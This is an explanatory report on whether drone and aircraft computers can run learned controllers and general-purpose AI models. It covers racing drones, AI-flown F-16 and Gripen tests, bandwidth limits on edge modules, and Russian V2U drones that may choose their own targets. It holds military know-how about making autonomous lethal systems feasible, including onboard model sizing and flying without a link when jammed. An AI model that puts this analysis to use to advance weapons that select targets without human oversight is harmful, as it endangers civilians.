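A computer that reacts within 50 milliseconds should be able to outfly a remote pilot, whose reactions and video link together take about 300 milliseconds, and in drone racing it sometimes does. Human racers watch live video from the drone through goggles and steer it through a course of gates at more than 100 kilometres an hour. An autonomous drone has to do the same with a computer it can carry. Test pilots in the United States and Sweden have also let learned controllers fly fighter aircraft, which have room for much larger computers.

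### Swift's races against human champions

Autonomous racing drones were slow at first. The fastest drone at the first competition, in 2016, flew at 0.6 metres a second, according to *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026). In 2019 a team from Delft University of Technology won a series with a $1 million prize. Its drone reached 9.2 metres a second but still took almost twice as long as a professional human pilot.

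Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich and Intel, reached about 22 metres a second in 2022. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that it won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, and most of its races against each pilot. Its best time beat the best human time by half a second.

Swift's software had one part for perception and one for control. A tracking camera and an inertial sensor estimated the drone's motion, but the estimate drifted, especially when high speed blurred the images. A neural network therefore found the corners of the gates in each image. Swift calculated the drone's position from these corners and a map of the course, and a filter used that position to correct the drift. The control network then received 31 numbers for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, the corners of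 the next gate and the previous command. It returned four numbers, for the total thrust and the rate of rotation about each axis, and an ordinary autopilot program turned these into motor commands.

Nearly all the computing went into perception. The control network has two layers of 128 artificial neurons, so each output takes about 21,000 multiplications. The gate detector processes images of 384 by 384 pixels, and its first layer applies eight filters of nine numbers each to every pixel. That layer alone takes over 10 million multiplications, about 500 times as many as the whole control network.

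Swift carried an Nvidia Jetson TX2, which took 40 milliseconds to run the detector on one image. It could process at most 25 images a second, fewer than the 30 its camera supplied, so a faster chip would have let Swift correct the drift more often. Its predecessors in 2019 carried the Jetson AGX Xavier, a newer and more powerful module, but flew at less than half Swift's speed, so the chip does not explain why Swift was faster.

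Swift's reaction time was 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it left the starting podium 120 milliseconds before they did. Only two of its losses were because it was slower. It lost four races by hitting a gate and four by colliding with the other drone, which its software could not detect.

The races took place under favourable conditions. Kaufmann and colleagues trained the control network by trial and error in a simulator, which took 50 minutes on a desktop workstation. They then flew the real drone around the course for about 50 seconds while external cameras tracked its exact position. This let them measure the errors in Swift's sensors, add similar errors to the simulator and train the network further. The human pilots also had a week to practise on the course. But they could cope with a change in lighting, which might have made Swift's perception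 fail, and they could fly on after a crash if the drone still worked.

### The 2025 race in Abu Dhabi

A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 removed some of Swift's advantages. The organisers supplied the drones and banned external tracking and precise measurement of the course. Each drone had one forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor. The racers had to fly two laps of a course with 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide, in a hall 100 metres long.

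The Delft team's system, MonoRace, did so in 16.56 seconds and reached 28 metres a second. The best human time in the knockout rounds between people and AI was 19.14 seconds. MonoRace beat three world-champion pilots in a row, making it the first autonomous drone to win an independently organised contest of this kind. The results list no finishing times for those pilots in the races they lost, and none for MonoRace in the final, so it presumably won the final by getting further round the course. The team published its work in *Science Robotics* in October 2026. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) dates the race to November 2025, seven months too late.

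MonoRace ran perception and control on separate chips. A Jetson Orin NX, which is more powerful than the Orin Nano but less powerful than the AGX Orin, processed 90 images a second. The control network ran 500 times a second on the drone's flight controller, an STM32H743 microcontroller. The network has three layers of 64 neurons and needs about 10,000 multiplications per output, or 5 million a second. Multiplications and additions together use about 1 percent of the microcontroller's rated speed. Unlike Swift's network, MonoRace's network sent commands directly to the motors. According to ESA (2025), the winning AI began in one of the European Space Agency's laboratories, and Bahnam and colleagues write that such networks were originally meant for landing spacecraft.

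Even the Orin NX could not process whole images fast enough. The Delft team therefore used the drone's estimated position to predict where the next gates would appear, and gave the network only that part of the image. If a gate was close, they shrank that part first. This method found 36 percent more gate corners than shrinking the whole image to the same size. It depends on a map of the gates, so a drone searching for something unexpected would need to process more of each image.

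Software also compensated for much of the delay. When an image arrived, the program corrected its estimate of where the drone had been when the camera took the image, then used later inertial measurements to update it. In a simulation with a 17-millisecond image delay, this reduced the typical position error from 29 centimetres to 10. At MonoRace's top speed, the drone travels 48 centimetres in 17 milliseconds.

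All the teams raced on the organisers' hardware, which is the strongest evidence that the computer did not cause the differences in their performance. Another team at the event, which describes its system in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), reached 43 kilometres an hour in the main time trial, while MonoRace reached about 100.

MonoRace's crashes had little to do with computing speed. Hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, making its readings so inaccurate that the drone lost track of its position. To fix this, the team had the software calculate acceleration from a model of the drone whenever the sensor's readings differed too much from the model's. A long camera cable also picked up interference, which corrupted between 8 and 75 percent of the images on ten flights. The drone completed the course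 with half its images corrupted. On the flight with 75 percent corrupted, it flew more than 25 metres without a valid image and passed through one gate before hitting another.

The faster networks were less reliable. The most reliable one finished 38 of 43 flights but took about 23 seconds, while the one that won the time trial finished 5 of 7. None of them could detect other drones, and in a race between four autonomous drones, MonoRace caught up with a slower one and flew into it. Bahnam and colleagues write that the main difficulty in fixing this will be detecting other drones without adding too much computation, so a faster chip would probably help.

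### A human win in 2026

The final of the next championship, in January 2026, was closer. TII Racing, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, set the fastest autonomous lap at 12.03 seconds, 0.8 seconds ahead of the Delft team, and then met the human champion MinChan Kim in a best-of-nine final. The score was 4–4 when the autonomous drone hit a gate and could not recover, according to the organisers' announcement (*A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight*, Business Wire). Kim was flying a course he "knew by heart" (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*), which made his slower reactions matter less.

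The head of the organising body said that the autonomous drones had become faster and more consistent since 2025 almost entirely through better software. The Delft team, whose drone had hit another in 2025, won the main race between several autonomous drones. *On Your Own* (2025), by researchers from the Technology Innovation Institute, lists the sport's open problems, which include estimating a drone's position reliably at extreme speeds, racing safely alongside people and other drones, and transferring software from simulation to reality. The list does not include faster computers, though they may make some of these problems easier to solve.

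### Flying through a forest on a $21 computer

Racing drones fly through gates at known positions, but a drone flying through a forest has to avoid unmapped trees. In *Back to Newton's Laws*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to do this and ran it on a Mango Pi, a computer that costs $21 and weighs 11 grams. The 365-gram drone flew through real woodland at up to 20 metres a second, twice the speed that Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues had reached with a neural network in 2021.

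Zhang and colleagues trained the network with a method called differentiable physics. They wrote their simulator as equations that a computer can differentiate, so the training program can calculate directly how a small change to any number in the network would alter the flight, and adjust the network accordingly. The program scores each flight on how well the drone keeps to the desired speed and direction, how far it stays from obstacles and how smoothly it flies. In ordinary trial-and-error training, the simulator gives only a measure of how well each flight went, and the program must use the results of many flights to estimate which changes to the network would help. In a comparison, differentiable physics took a tenth as many simulated steps as trial and error.

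The calculation becomes unstable over long flights because the effect of an early command grows at every later step. Zhang and colleagues solved this by giving less weight to effects further in the future, which also stopped the program from training the drone to avoid trees it could not yet see. The simulation represented the drone as a single moving point and the obstacles as simple shapes such as spheres and cylinders.

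The network needs so little computing because its input is tiny. A depth camera measures the distance to whatever is in front of it, and software reduces each picture to 16 by 12 points, keeping the nearest distance in each area. Processing one picture takes a few tens of millions of calculations, compared with 5 billion for the smallest YOLO26 object detector. The Mango Pi processes a picture in 3.74 milliseconds, according to the supplement to the 2025 journal version, *Learning vision-based agile flight via differentiable physics*. The camera delivers 15 pictures a second, so at 20 metres a second the drone flies 1.3 metres between pictures, but only 7 centimetres while the network runs.

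In simulated forests, a larger network using depth images with 64 times as many pixels did better in training but crashed more often in tests, perhaps because it had learned details that real, noisy depth images do not reproduce. The drone did not need a separate program to estimate its position and speed, a task that takes a lot of computing in other systems. In ten flights at each of three speeds, it did as well without such a program as with an external tracking system. A version that relied on a standard onboard position program crashed more often, especially at high speed.

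The $21 price is somewhat misleading because it leaves out the depth camera, which costs more than ten times as much as the Mango Pi and has its own processor for calculating distances. The drone also only avoids obstacles. Its network cannot tell a truck from a boulder, because its input is just 192 distances.

The table compares the three drones.

| Drone | Computer | Images per second | Sensors | Top speed | What the software had in advance |
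|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift (2022) | Jetson TX2 | 30, of which the gate detector could use 25 | Tracking camera, inertial sensor | about 22 m/s | Map of the course |
| MonoRace (2025) | Jetson Orin NX and a microcontroller | 90 | One camera, inertial sensor | 28 m/s | Map of the course |
| Forest drone (2024) | Mango Pi | 15 | Depth camera, inertial sensor | 20 m/s | Direction to fly in |

### Simulated dogfights and the X-62A

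In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI agents flew simulated F-16s against one another. The winning agent, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five rounds to none in a simulated dogfight. The simulation gave the agents their opponent's exact position and movement, whereas the pilot had to keep the other aircraft in sight through a virtual-reality headset. The agents therefore needed no perception, which took most of the computing on the racing drones. Their success showed that a learned controller could find winning manoeuvres, but it did not show that an aircraft could supply the information the controller needed.

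DARPA then moved its agents to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified by the US Air Force for experiments. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights, in December 2022. Four organisations flew their own agents against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. They had no major problems, but the aircraft behaved somewhat differently from the simulation. An AI agent flew the X-62A for more than 17 hours during the December tests, according to ASDNews' *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy* (2023).

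According to the same article, the central computer in the aircraft's autonomy system is Lockheed Martin's Enterprise Mission Computer version 2, or "Einstein Box". Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the system could host software from different developers. Without knowing the computer's speed or the agents' update rate, we cannot tell from the flights how small a chip would have been enough.

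In September 2023, two years after an Air Force target date for such a fight, the X-62A fought a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from meeting, and a delay of 50 milliseconds would have taken less than a twentieth of that time.

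In 2023 the F-16 most likely reported its own position to the X-62A over a data link. The X-62A probably did not find it with a radar of its own, because the Air Force did not award Raytheon a contract to equip it with one until December 2025, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). With a data link, the agents would have received the opponent's position as a few numbers, as they had in the simulator, though with some delay and error. Choosing a manoeuvre from such numbers need not take much more computing than steering a racing drone.

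Officials said the agents "performed well" but withheld the results for national security reasons, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*. The programme manager said the purpose was to establish a way to test such agents safely, which made who won less important.

The safety record is better documented. Two pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the AI off, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. This statement does not cover all 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Even if it did, 21 flights without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 13 percent per flight. The sample for any one version of the software is smaller still, because the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the tests and could switch between versions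 of an agent in mid-air.

Such rapid changes were possible because the pilots and a separate safety system could take over. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said a related programme could update its agents and fly them again within hours. The Aviationist reports that Lockheed Martin engineers later did the same with software for evading missiles.

### Centaur and the uncrewed fighters

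In May and June 2025, the German company Helsing and the Swedish aircraft maker Saab tested an AI agent in air combat beyond visual range. On three flights, Helsing's agent, Centaur, flew a Gripen E with a safety pilot on board, manoeuvred against distant targets and told the pilot when to fire. On the third flight the target was a real Gripen D. The Gripen E was already in production as a combat aircraft, and Saab had designed its electronics so that engineers could add such software without changing the programs that keep the aircraft flying. Combat at this range leaves more time for each decision than a dogfight does, so it depends less on quick reactions and more on what the sensors can detect. Like the X-62A flights, these were demonstrations, so they do not measure how often the agent would beat human pilots.

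The US Air Force is also testing autonomy software on two uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. It buys the mission software separately from the aircraft. Collins Aerospace supplies it for the YFQ-42A, and Shield AI, one of the developers that flew agents on the X-62A, supplies it for the YFQ-44A. In February 2026, Collins's software flew the YFQ-42A for more than four hours while an operator on the ground sent it commands. The flight is good evidence that the software runs on the jet's own computer and follows commands, but following commands is much easier than fighting an opponent.

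### From races and test flights to combat

All of these experiments were easier than combat in some ways, but not all of the differences require a faster chip. The use of a known course is probably the least important difference. The forest drone had no map and a much weaker computer than Swift, but it flew almost as fast, so a drone can avoid unfamiliar obstacles at high speed with very little computing.

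A bigger problem is that an enemy aircraft will not transmit its position. A fighter can use radar, but a one-degree error in direction puts the estimated position of an aircraft 600 metres away off by about 10 metres, and the enemy may jam the radar. A small drone has to find its opponent in camera images. Larger networks are better at detecting distant objects, so a chip that can run them could make a real difference.

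Nobody in the experiments tried to deceive the AI. MonoRace could fly with half its images corrupted because its software ignored the corrupted parts, which did not look like gates, but an enemy makes decoys to look like real targets. The F-16 pilot who fought the X-62A was on the same side as its testers. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force's test pilot school, said that trusting the agents meant checking that they achieved their objectives while following the safety rules that human pilots learn. An enemy pilot may break those rules, and a faster chip would not give developers examples of how enemy pilots do so.

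How much these weaknesses matter depends on the consequences of a failure. MonoRace's most reliable network failed on about one flight in nine. That rate would be acceptable for a cheap attack drone that already misses its target more often than that, but far too high for a fighter. Valpiani said in April 2024 that there was still no way to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

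## When general-purpose models could run on a drone

The network that flew Swift needs only about 21,000 multiplications per command, but it can only race. A human pilot also interprets the scene, and may notice that the truck ahead is full of refugees or that smoke has hidden the landing site. General-purpose models might be able to do this because they are trained on a wide range of text and images, but their billions of parameters make them hard to run on a drone's computer.

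The most direct study of the question is *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, released by the research institute GovAI in November 2026. It compares models with human drone operators, and the models' hardware requirements with what drones can carry. Small, narrow models respond quickly but cannot handle many of the complex decisions a battlefield requires. Large models can take context into account, but nobody has yet shown that they do so reliably in changing conditions, and they are too slow for many fast-paced tasks. The best of them also need too much memory to fit on a drone. GovAI forecasts that models as capable as today's best will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years.

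Size and speed are separate obstacles. A model fits if the computer has enough memory to hold it, but how quickly it answers depends mostly on how fast the chip can read that memory.

### Why memory bandwidth limits the speed of an answer

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. For each token, the chip has to use nearly all of the model's parameters. It can't keep them close at hand, because the fast memory inside the GPU of a Jetson AGX Orin holds about 7 megabytes, going by the specifications in *EdgeReasoning* (2025), and the model takes up gigabytes. So the chip fetches the whole model from main memory for every token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting limit:

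tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the model.

A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in 4 bits. The Jetson Orin Nano reads 102 gigabytes a second from memory and must read the whole model for each token, so it can produce at most about 25 tokens a second. A 40-token answer, roughly 30 words, takes 1.6 seconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 32 metres.

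The table gives the shortest possible time for a 40-token answer on four computers.

| Computer | Memory bandwidth | 8 billion parameters (4 GB) | 70 billion parameters (35 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | 102 GB/s | 1.6 s | does not fit |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 205 GB/s | 0.8 s | 6.8 s |
| Jetson Thor | 273 GB/s | 0.6 s | 5.1 s |
| Data-centre GPU (H100) | 3,350 GB/s | 0.05 s | 0.4 s |

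Faster arithmetic would not shorten these times. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) considers a 70-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre GPU. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, more than one A100 can hold. Even if the model fit, memory bandwidth would limit it to 14 tokens a second, and the chip's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

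Arithmetic speed matters more when a model reads its input than when it writes an answer, because the chip processes all the tokens of a picture and an instruction together and reads the parameters only once for all of them. *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026) found that, on the Orin Nano, tasks with long inputs and short answers came close to the chip's computing limit, while bandwidth limited those with long answers. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) counts 256 tokens for a small camera picture and 32 for an instruction. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4.6 trillion operations to process these 288 tokens. The Orin Nano can do at most about 17 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the input adds at least another quarter of a second.

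Real programs run slower than the formula allows. In *EdgeReasoning*, two 8-billion-parameter models on an AGX Orin produced 6.6 and 7.8 tokens a second, below the formula's limit of about 13 at 16 bits per parameter. One was a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It got 61.7 percent of the test questions right, compared with 58.3 percent for the ordinary model, but took 143 seconds per question instead of 2.5. In 143 seconds, a drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover almost 3 kilometres. Each of the reasoning model's answers used about 4,200 joules, enough to keep a one-kilogram quadcopter in the air for around half a minute.

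### A trillion parameters

The largest models have a trillion parameters or more. At 4 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, almost four times the memory of a Jetson Thor. Holding them takes seven H100s. Nvidia's standard server has eight, which together could produce about 54 tokens a second, but it weighs some 130 kilograms and draws up to 10 kilowatts. The server is too heavy for a quadcopter to lift, though a fighter's generators could probably power it.

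Most models of this size use only some of their parameters for each token. The software company Druva reports that the number used per token has stayed between roughly 10 and 55 billion for two years, while total sizes have passed a trillion and capability has risen steeply. If a model uses 40 billion parameters per token, the chip reads 20 gigabytes instead of 500, and Thor's bandwidth would allow almost 14 tokens a second. But the next token may need different parameters, so the computer still has to keep all 500 gigabytes in fast memory. A fast solid-state drive could store them, but at 7 gigabytes a second it would take almost 3 seconds to supply the parameters for one token.

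### Vision-language-action models on edge modules

Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction, such as "land beside the red car", and output movements rather than sentences. Developers built most of them for robot arms, but in 2026 several groups timed them on computer modules that a drone might carry.

The first results were discouraging. In *Characterizing VLA Models*, Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan (2026) timed MolmoAct-7B, which reasons before it acts, on the AGX Orin and Thor. The model was 200 to 300 times too slow to give ten commands a second, taking 20 to 30 seconds per step. Generating tokens took up to three-quarters of that time. By their figures, Thor has five times the computing speed of the AGX Orin, but it ran the model only 1.4 times as fast, close to the 1.3-fold difference in memory bandwidth. They also simulated models with up to 100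 billion parameters on hypothetical modules with up to eight times Thor's bandwidth, and the larger models still did not reach ten commands a second.

Other designs are much faster. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, ran 18 models on Thor and found times from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds. The number of parameters explained only 9 percent of the variation. The times depended mainly on how many steps the model had to take one after another. VLA-0 writes its movements as decimal numbers, which takes 208 tokens generated one at a time. GR00T N1.7 is nearly as large but 53 times as fast, because it produces 16 movements together and refines them in a few passes.

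Better software and numbers stored in fewer bits then cut GR00T's time from 119 milliseconds to 46, and that of another model, π0.5, from 318 to 44. Xu and colleagues could get the full gain for only these two models, because nobody had written the necessary software for the other 16. Memory bandwidth still limited the step that generates the movements, but the largest share of GR00T's remaining time was spent preparing images on Thor's ordinary processor.

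*LiteVLA-H* (Williams, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a model made for drones. The model has 256 million parameters, about a sixteenth as many as π0.5, and outputs almost 20 commands a second on an AGX Orin. It can also produce a one-sentence description of the scene in 150 milliseconds. An ordinary autopilot keeps the drone stable in the meantime.

| Model | Parameters | Module | Time per output | Timed by |
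|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteVLA-H | 0.26 billion | AGX Orin | 51 ms | Williams and colleagues |
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | Thor | 77 ms | Xu and colleagues |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.1 billion | Thor | 119 ms, or 46 ms optimised | Xu and colleagues |
| π0.5 | 4.1 billion | Thor | 318 ms, or 44 ms optimised | Xu and colleagues |
| VLA-0 | 3.8 billion | Thor | 6.3 s | Xu and colleagues |
| MolmoAct-7B | 7 billion | AGX Orin and Thor | 20–30 s | Vishwanathan and colleagues |

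The fastest times are near the 50 milliseconds assumed earlier for an onboard computer that dodges obstacles, though they exclude camera and motor delays. Hardware therefore does not rule out steering with a model of a few billion parameters, at least on a drone large enough to power a Thor.

Many of these models also gain speed by planning several movements at once. In Xu and colleagues' test, 10 of the 19 set-ups were fast enough, meaning they produced movements at the rate a simulated robot arm carries them out, 20 a second. By default, π0.5 plans 50 movements at once, or 2.5 seconds' worth at that rate. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel 50 metres on old information if it carried out the whole plan before looking again. To look more often, the module would have to run the model more often.

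Larger models run even more slowly. Jiang and colleagues at Nvidia calculated that Thor could run a 2.7-billion-parameter model at most 19 times a second, a 9-billion-parameter model 3.9 times and a 17-billion-parameter model 2.1 times. An 81-billion-parameter model would not fit in its memory at 16-bit precision. They calculated that Nvidia's B100 data-centre GPU could run the 2.7-billion-parameter model 314 times a second and the 81-billion-parameter model almost 10 times. Carefully written software on a gaming GPU reached 73 to 83 percent of the speeds they predicted for that GPU.

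A model for docking a lunar rover shows how little arithmetic speed can matter. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) puts the model's minimum running time at 108 milliseconds on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming GPU, and 340 milliseconds on Thor. Thor's 16-bit arithmetic is slightly faster than the figure used for the RTX 5090, but the RTX 5090 has over six times the memory bandwidth. The RTX 5090 also draws up to 575 watts. The model's measured time on that GPU was 225 milliseconds, about twice the minimum, which is probably fast enough for a slow rover.

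### Smaller models and what they lose

Storing each parameter in fewer bits sometimes lets a model run on a device whose memory would otherwise be too small. In *BitPrefill* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter did not fit in the Orin Nano's memory, which all the module's software shares. A version that limits each parameter to three possible values fit and processed a 512-token prompt in 277 milliseconds.

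The gain in speed is often smaller than the formula suggests. In *BitNest* (2026), going from 16 bits to 8 raised the speed of a 7-billion-parameter model on a Jetson Orin NX from 6.0 tokens a second to 7.8, although halving the model's size should nearly have doubled it. Speculative decoding, a method that drafts several tokens with little computation and has the full model check them together, raised the speed to just over 9. *BitMTP* (2026) reports a larger improvement from training a 2-billion-parameter model, already stored at under two bits per parameter, to predict several tokens at a time. On a coding test, its speed on a Jetson Orin rose from 19 tokens a second to 62. That increase is proportionally larger than the difference in bandwidth between an Orin Nano and a Thor, and it adds no weight to the drone. Code is fairly predictable, so the gain may be smaller for descriptions of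 a battlefield.

Compressing a model to fewer bits can change what it does. Xu and colleagues compared the movements of their compressed models with those of the 16-bit versions, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was at least 0.998 at 8 bits but could fall to 0.93 at 4 bits. Compiling π0.5 reorganises the program and is not supposed to alter its output, but even this could reverse a command to the robot's gripper. A developer therefore has to test the model again after compressing it.

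Distillation trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. The small model can come close on the kinds of question it was trained on, but it has fewer parameters to store everything else, and war will produce situations missing from the training set. Specialising a small model can narrow it in a similar way. When Williams and colleagues trained theirs on flying alone, it scored 0.42 on recognising what was visible from the air. Adding aerial descriptions and general pictures to the training raised the score to 0.80, while success at flying fell by only about one percentage point. So a developer can preserve some breadth with little loss in flying performance, though a model this small has much less breadth than a large one to begin with.

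### A slow planner above a fast controller

Since mission decisions can wait a few seconds, a large model can make them while smaller programs track objects and avoid trees. BAE Systems' *How AI can help frontline drone operators* describes a drone controller of this kind, in which language models interpret the task and changes in the surroundings, and other models recognise objects in real time. Jiang and colleagues calculated that if a single vision-language-action model were split in a similar way, with the large part updating only five times a second, Thor could produce 28 commands a second instead of 19.

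The disadvantage is that the fast programs act on the planner's last decision. Suppose the planner tells a drone to follow a truck, and the truck then stops and soldiers climb out with their hands up. The tracking program recognises only vehicles, so it keeps the drone on course. If the planner needs 2 seconds to interpret a new picture, a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 40 metres before the surrender can affect its course. Near the end of an attack, it can hit the truck before then. If a person only approves the target at the start, the drone likewise acts on an outdated decision.

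### Computing on another aircraft or on the ground

Remote computing can be faster than onboard computing as long as the link works. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a robot that sends its pictures to a B100 over a good 5G connection gets its commands back in 28 milliseconds, compared with 53 for an onboard Thor. Over 4G, the remote computer takes 73 milliseconds, or 273 if it is in a distant data centre. Splitting a model between the robot and the server is usually a bad compromise, because sending the server's intermediate results over 5G takes about 258 milliseconds.

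Remote computing also works with very cheap aircraft. In *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions*, Gorpynich (2026) connected Anthropic's model Claude to a toy quadcopter over Wi-Fi. A status request took 51 milliseconds round trip. The drone sends 30 pictures a second, but Claude uses only the newest one for each decision. Gorpynich still thinks at least part of the model has to run on the drone, because most of its decisions cannot wait seconds.

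In a war, the enemy can jam the link between a drone and a remote computer. Jamming that slows the link without cutting it might stop the computer from steering the drone but still let it plan. Steering needs a steady stream of pictures with little delay, while a planner that receives one compressed picture of 100 kilobytes every 5 seconds needs only 160 kilobits a second, about a ten-thousandth of the data rate of uncompressed high-definition video. If the link fails completely, the drone can use only the models it carries.

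A larger aircraft flying nearby could carry the computer. The shorter link to the drone would be harder to jam, but the aircraft would be as tempting a target as a mobile data centre near the front. GovAI expects militaries to field their most sophisticated autonomy first on systems that use such external computers and on small numbers of large, expensive aircraft. Cheap mass-produced drones would run more limited models on board.

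### The trend behind the forecast

GovAI's forecast depends on how fast models shrink. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared benchmark results for more than 5,000 language models and found that the size needed for a competitive score had fallen more than tenfold in a year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that a single top gaming GPU can run models as good as the world's best were 6 to 12 months earlier.

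If today's best model takes up 500 gigabytes, an equally capable one would have to be a hundred times smaller to fit in 5 gigabytes, which would leave an Orin Nano some memory for its other software. That would take roughly two years if the required size shrinks tenfold every year, or three if it shrinks a little under fivefold. Thor could hold a 100-gigabyte model, which would be available in about eight months at the faster rate. These estimates agree fairly well with GovAI's range of at least one to three years.

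The starting size is uncertain because the leading companies do not publish the sizes of their best models. Druva mentions a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Starting from that size would add about five months at the faster rate. The rate may also be misleading. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. GovAI assumes in its forecast that hardware constraints stay as they are, so a lighter module with more memory would bring the date forward.

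Someone also has to make the small models and let armies use them. GovAI writes that the leading American companies keep their parameters private and do not prioritise models that run outside data centres. The companies may also refuse to put their models on drones in combat zones, where an enemy could steal the parameters. Open models avoid these restrictions, but the best ones are Chinese, which is awkward for the US military. Running models on "most drones" would also be hard because even an Orin Nano costs several times as much as the guidance modules on Ukraine's cheap attack drones.

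A model will probably fit on a drone well before it is fast enough to be of much use there. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory and the AGX Orin has 64, so by Epoch AI's estimate, a drone that can carry an AGX Orin already has room for a model about as good as the best models of a year ago. If that model takes up 30 gigabytes and uses all of its parameters for each token, the RTX 5090 can produce up to 60 tokens a second and the AGX Orin up to 7. An answer that needs 1,100 tokens of reasoning, roughly the amount in the *EdgeReasoning* test, would take more than two and a half minutes on the AGX Orin.

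GovAI similarly cautions that its forecast date indicates only when drones could physically carry today's level of capability. Using it in combat would also require faster answers and better performance at flying tasks. Models are getting better at such tasks. Anthropic and the company Andon Labs tested general-purpose models on a real drone and made a benchmark, Drone-Bench, from a type of task used in aerial surveillance. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became the first model to pass the benchmark, according to *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026). If small models match today's best within three years, a drone might then be able to perform this kind of task without a communications link.

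However, surveillance without an opponent is much easier than combat, and GovAI still considers AI models brittle in unpredictable and contested surroundings. It advises the US military to keep training large numbers of drone pilots for the foreseeable future and to develop tests of whether autonomous systems meet human standards of decision-making in harsh conditions. It also expects militaries to field less reliable systems before autonomous systems meet those standards, especially for non-lethal tasks and in places without civilians or friendly troops.

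## What drones that chose their own targets show

The drones that have reportedly chosen their own targets in the war in Ukraine did not need a general-purpose model. The Russian drones carried a Jetson Orin, from a family of modules that can run a small object detector in a few milliseconds. If the reports are right, these attacks are the strongest evidence that current chips already permit self-targeting, because they took place in a war, while the Swedish test took place on a range with three known types of vehicle. One such attack is enough to show that the hardware can support self-targeting, but not how often it succeeds.

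### The V2U

The V2U is a small Russian attack drone that carries up to 3 kilograms of explosive for 40 to 60 kilometres. Ukrainian investigators took captured ones apart and found a Jetson Orin computer on a circuit board from the Chinese company Leetop, according to the CSIS study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026). Leetop sells that board for the Orin Nano and the Orin NX, so the V2U probably has one of these smaller modules and not an AGX Orin. It reportedly runs YOLOv5, an older and less accurate detector family than YOLO26.

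The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the LTE mobile network, so an operator could still have directed them. Those it intercepted in October and November had no modem or other communication link. They flew low and navigated without GPS, using a laser altimeter and a camera. Their computers matched the camera's pictures with stored images of the terrain.

In April 2026 Bondar concluded that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". Bondar reasoned that nobody can send a target to a drone with no communications link. If the drone also carries a detector, and Ukrainian soldiers have seen V2Us search an area and attack things in it, the software most likely chose the targets.

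At most, this evidence makes it likely that the V2U has chosen its own targets. A drone without a radio can also fly to coordinates loaded before launch, as cruise missiles did in the 1980s. DroneXL argues that such a drone would have no use for a Jetson, but the V2U needs a capable computer to match pictures of the terrain even if a human picks the target. The detector is better evidence than the missing radio or the Jetson. Bondar acknowledges that the components alone do not confirm autonomy, and according to DroneXL, a human picked the target on some V2U flights and the software only steered the last part of the flight.

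The combat reports are even weaker evidence. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. But V2Us from the following two months still had modems, so a person may have ordered the change of route. Bondar also suggests, as an inference, that the drones recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, which would let six or seven fly as a group without radio. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) still lists a two-way LTE link for the V2U, which fits the earlier drones but not the later ones.

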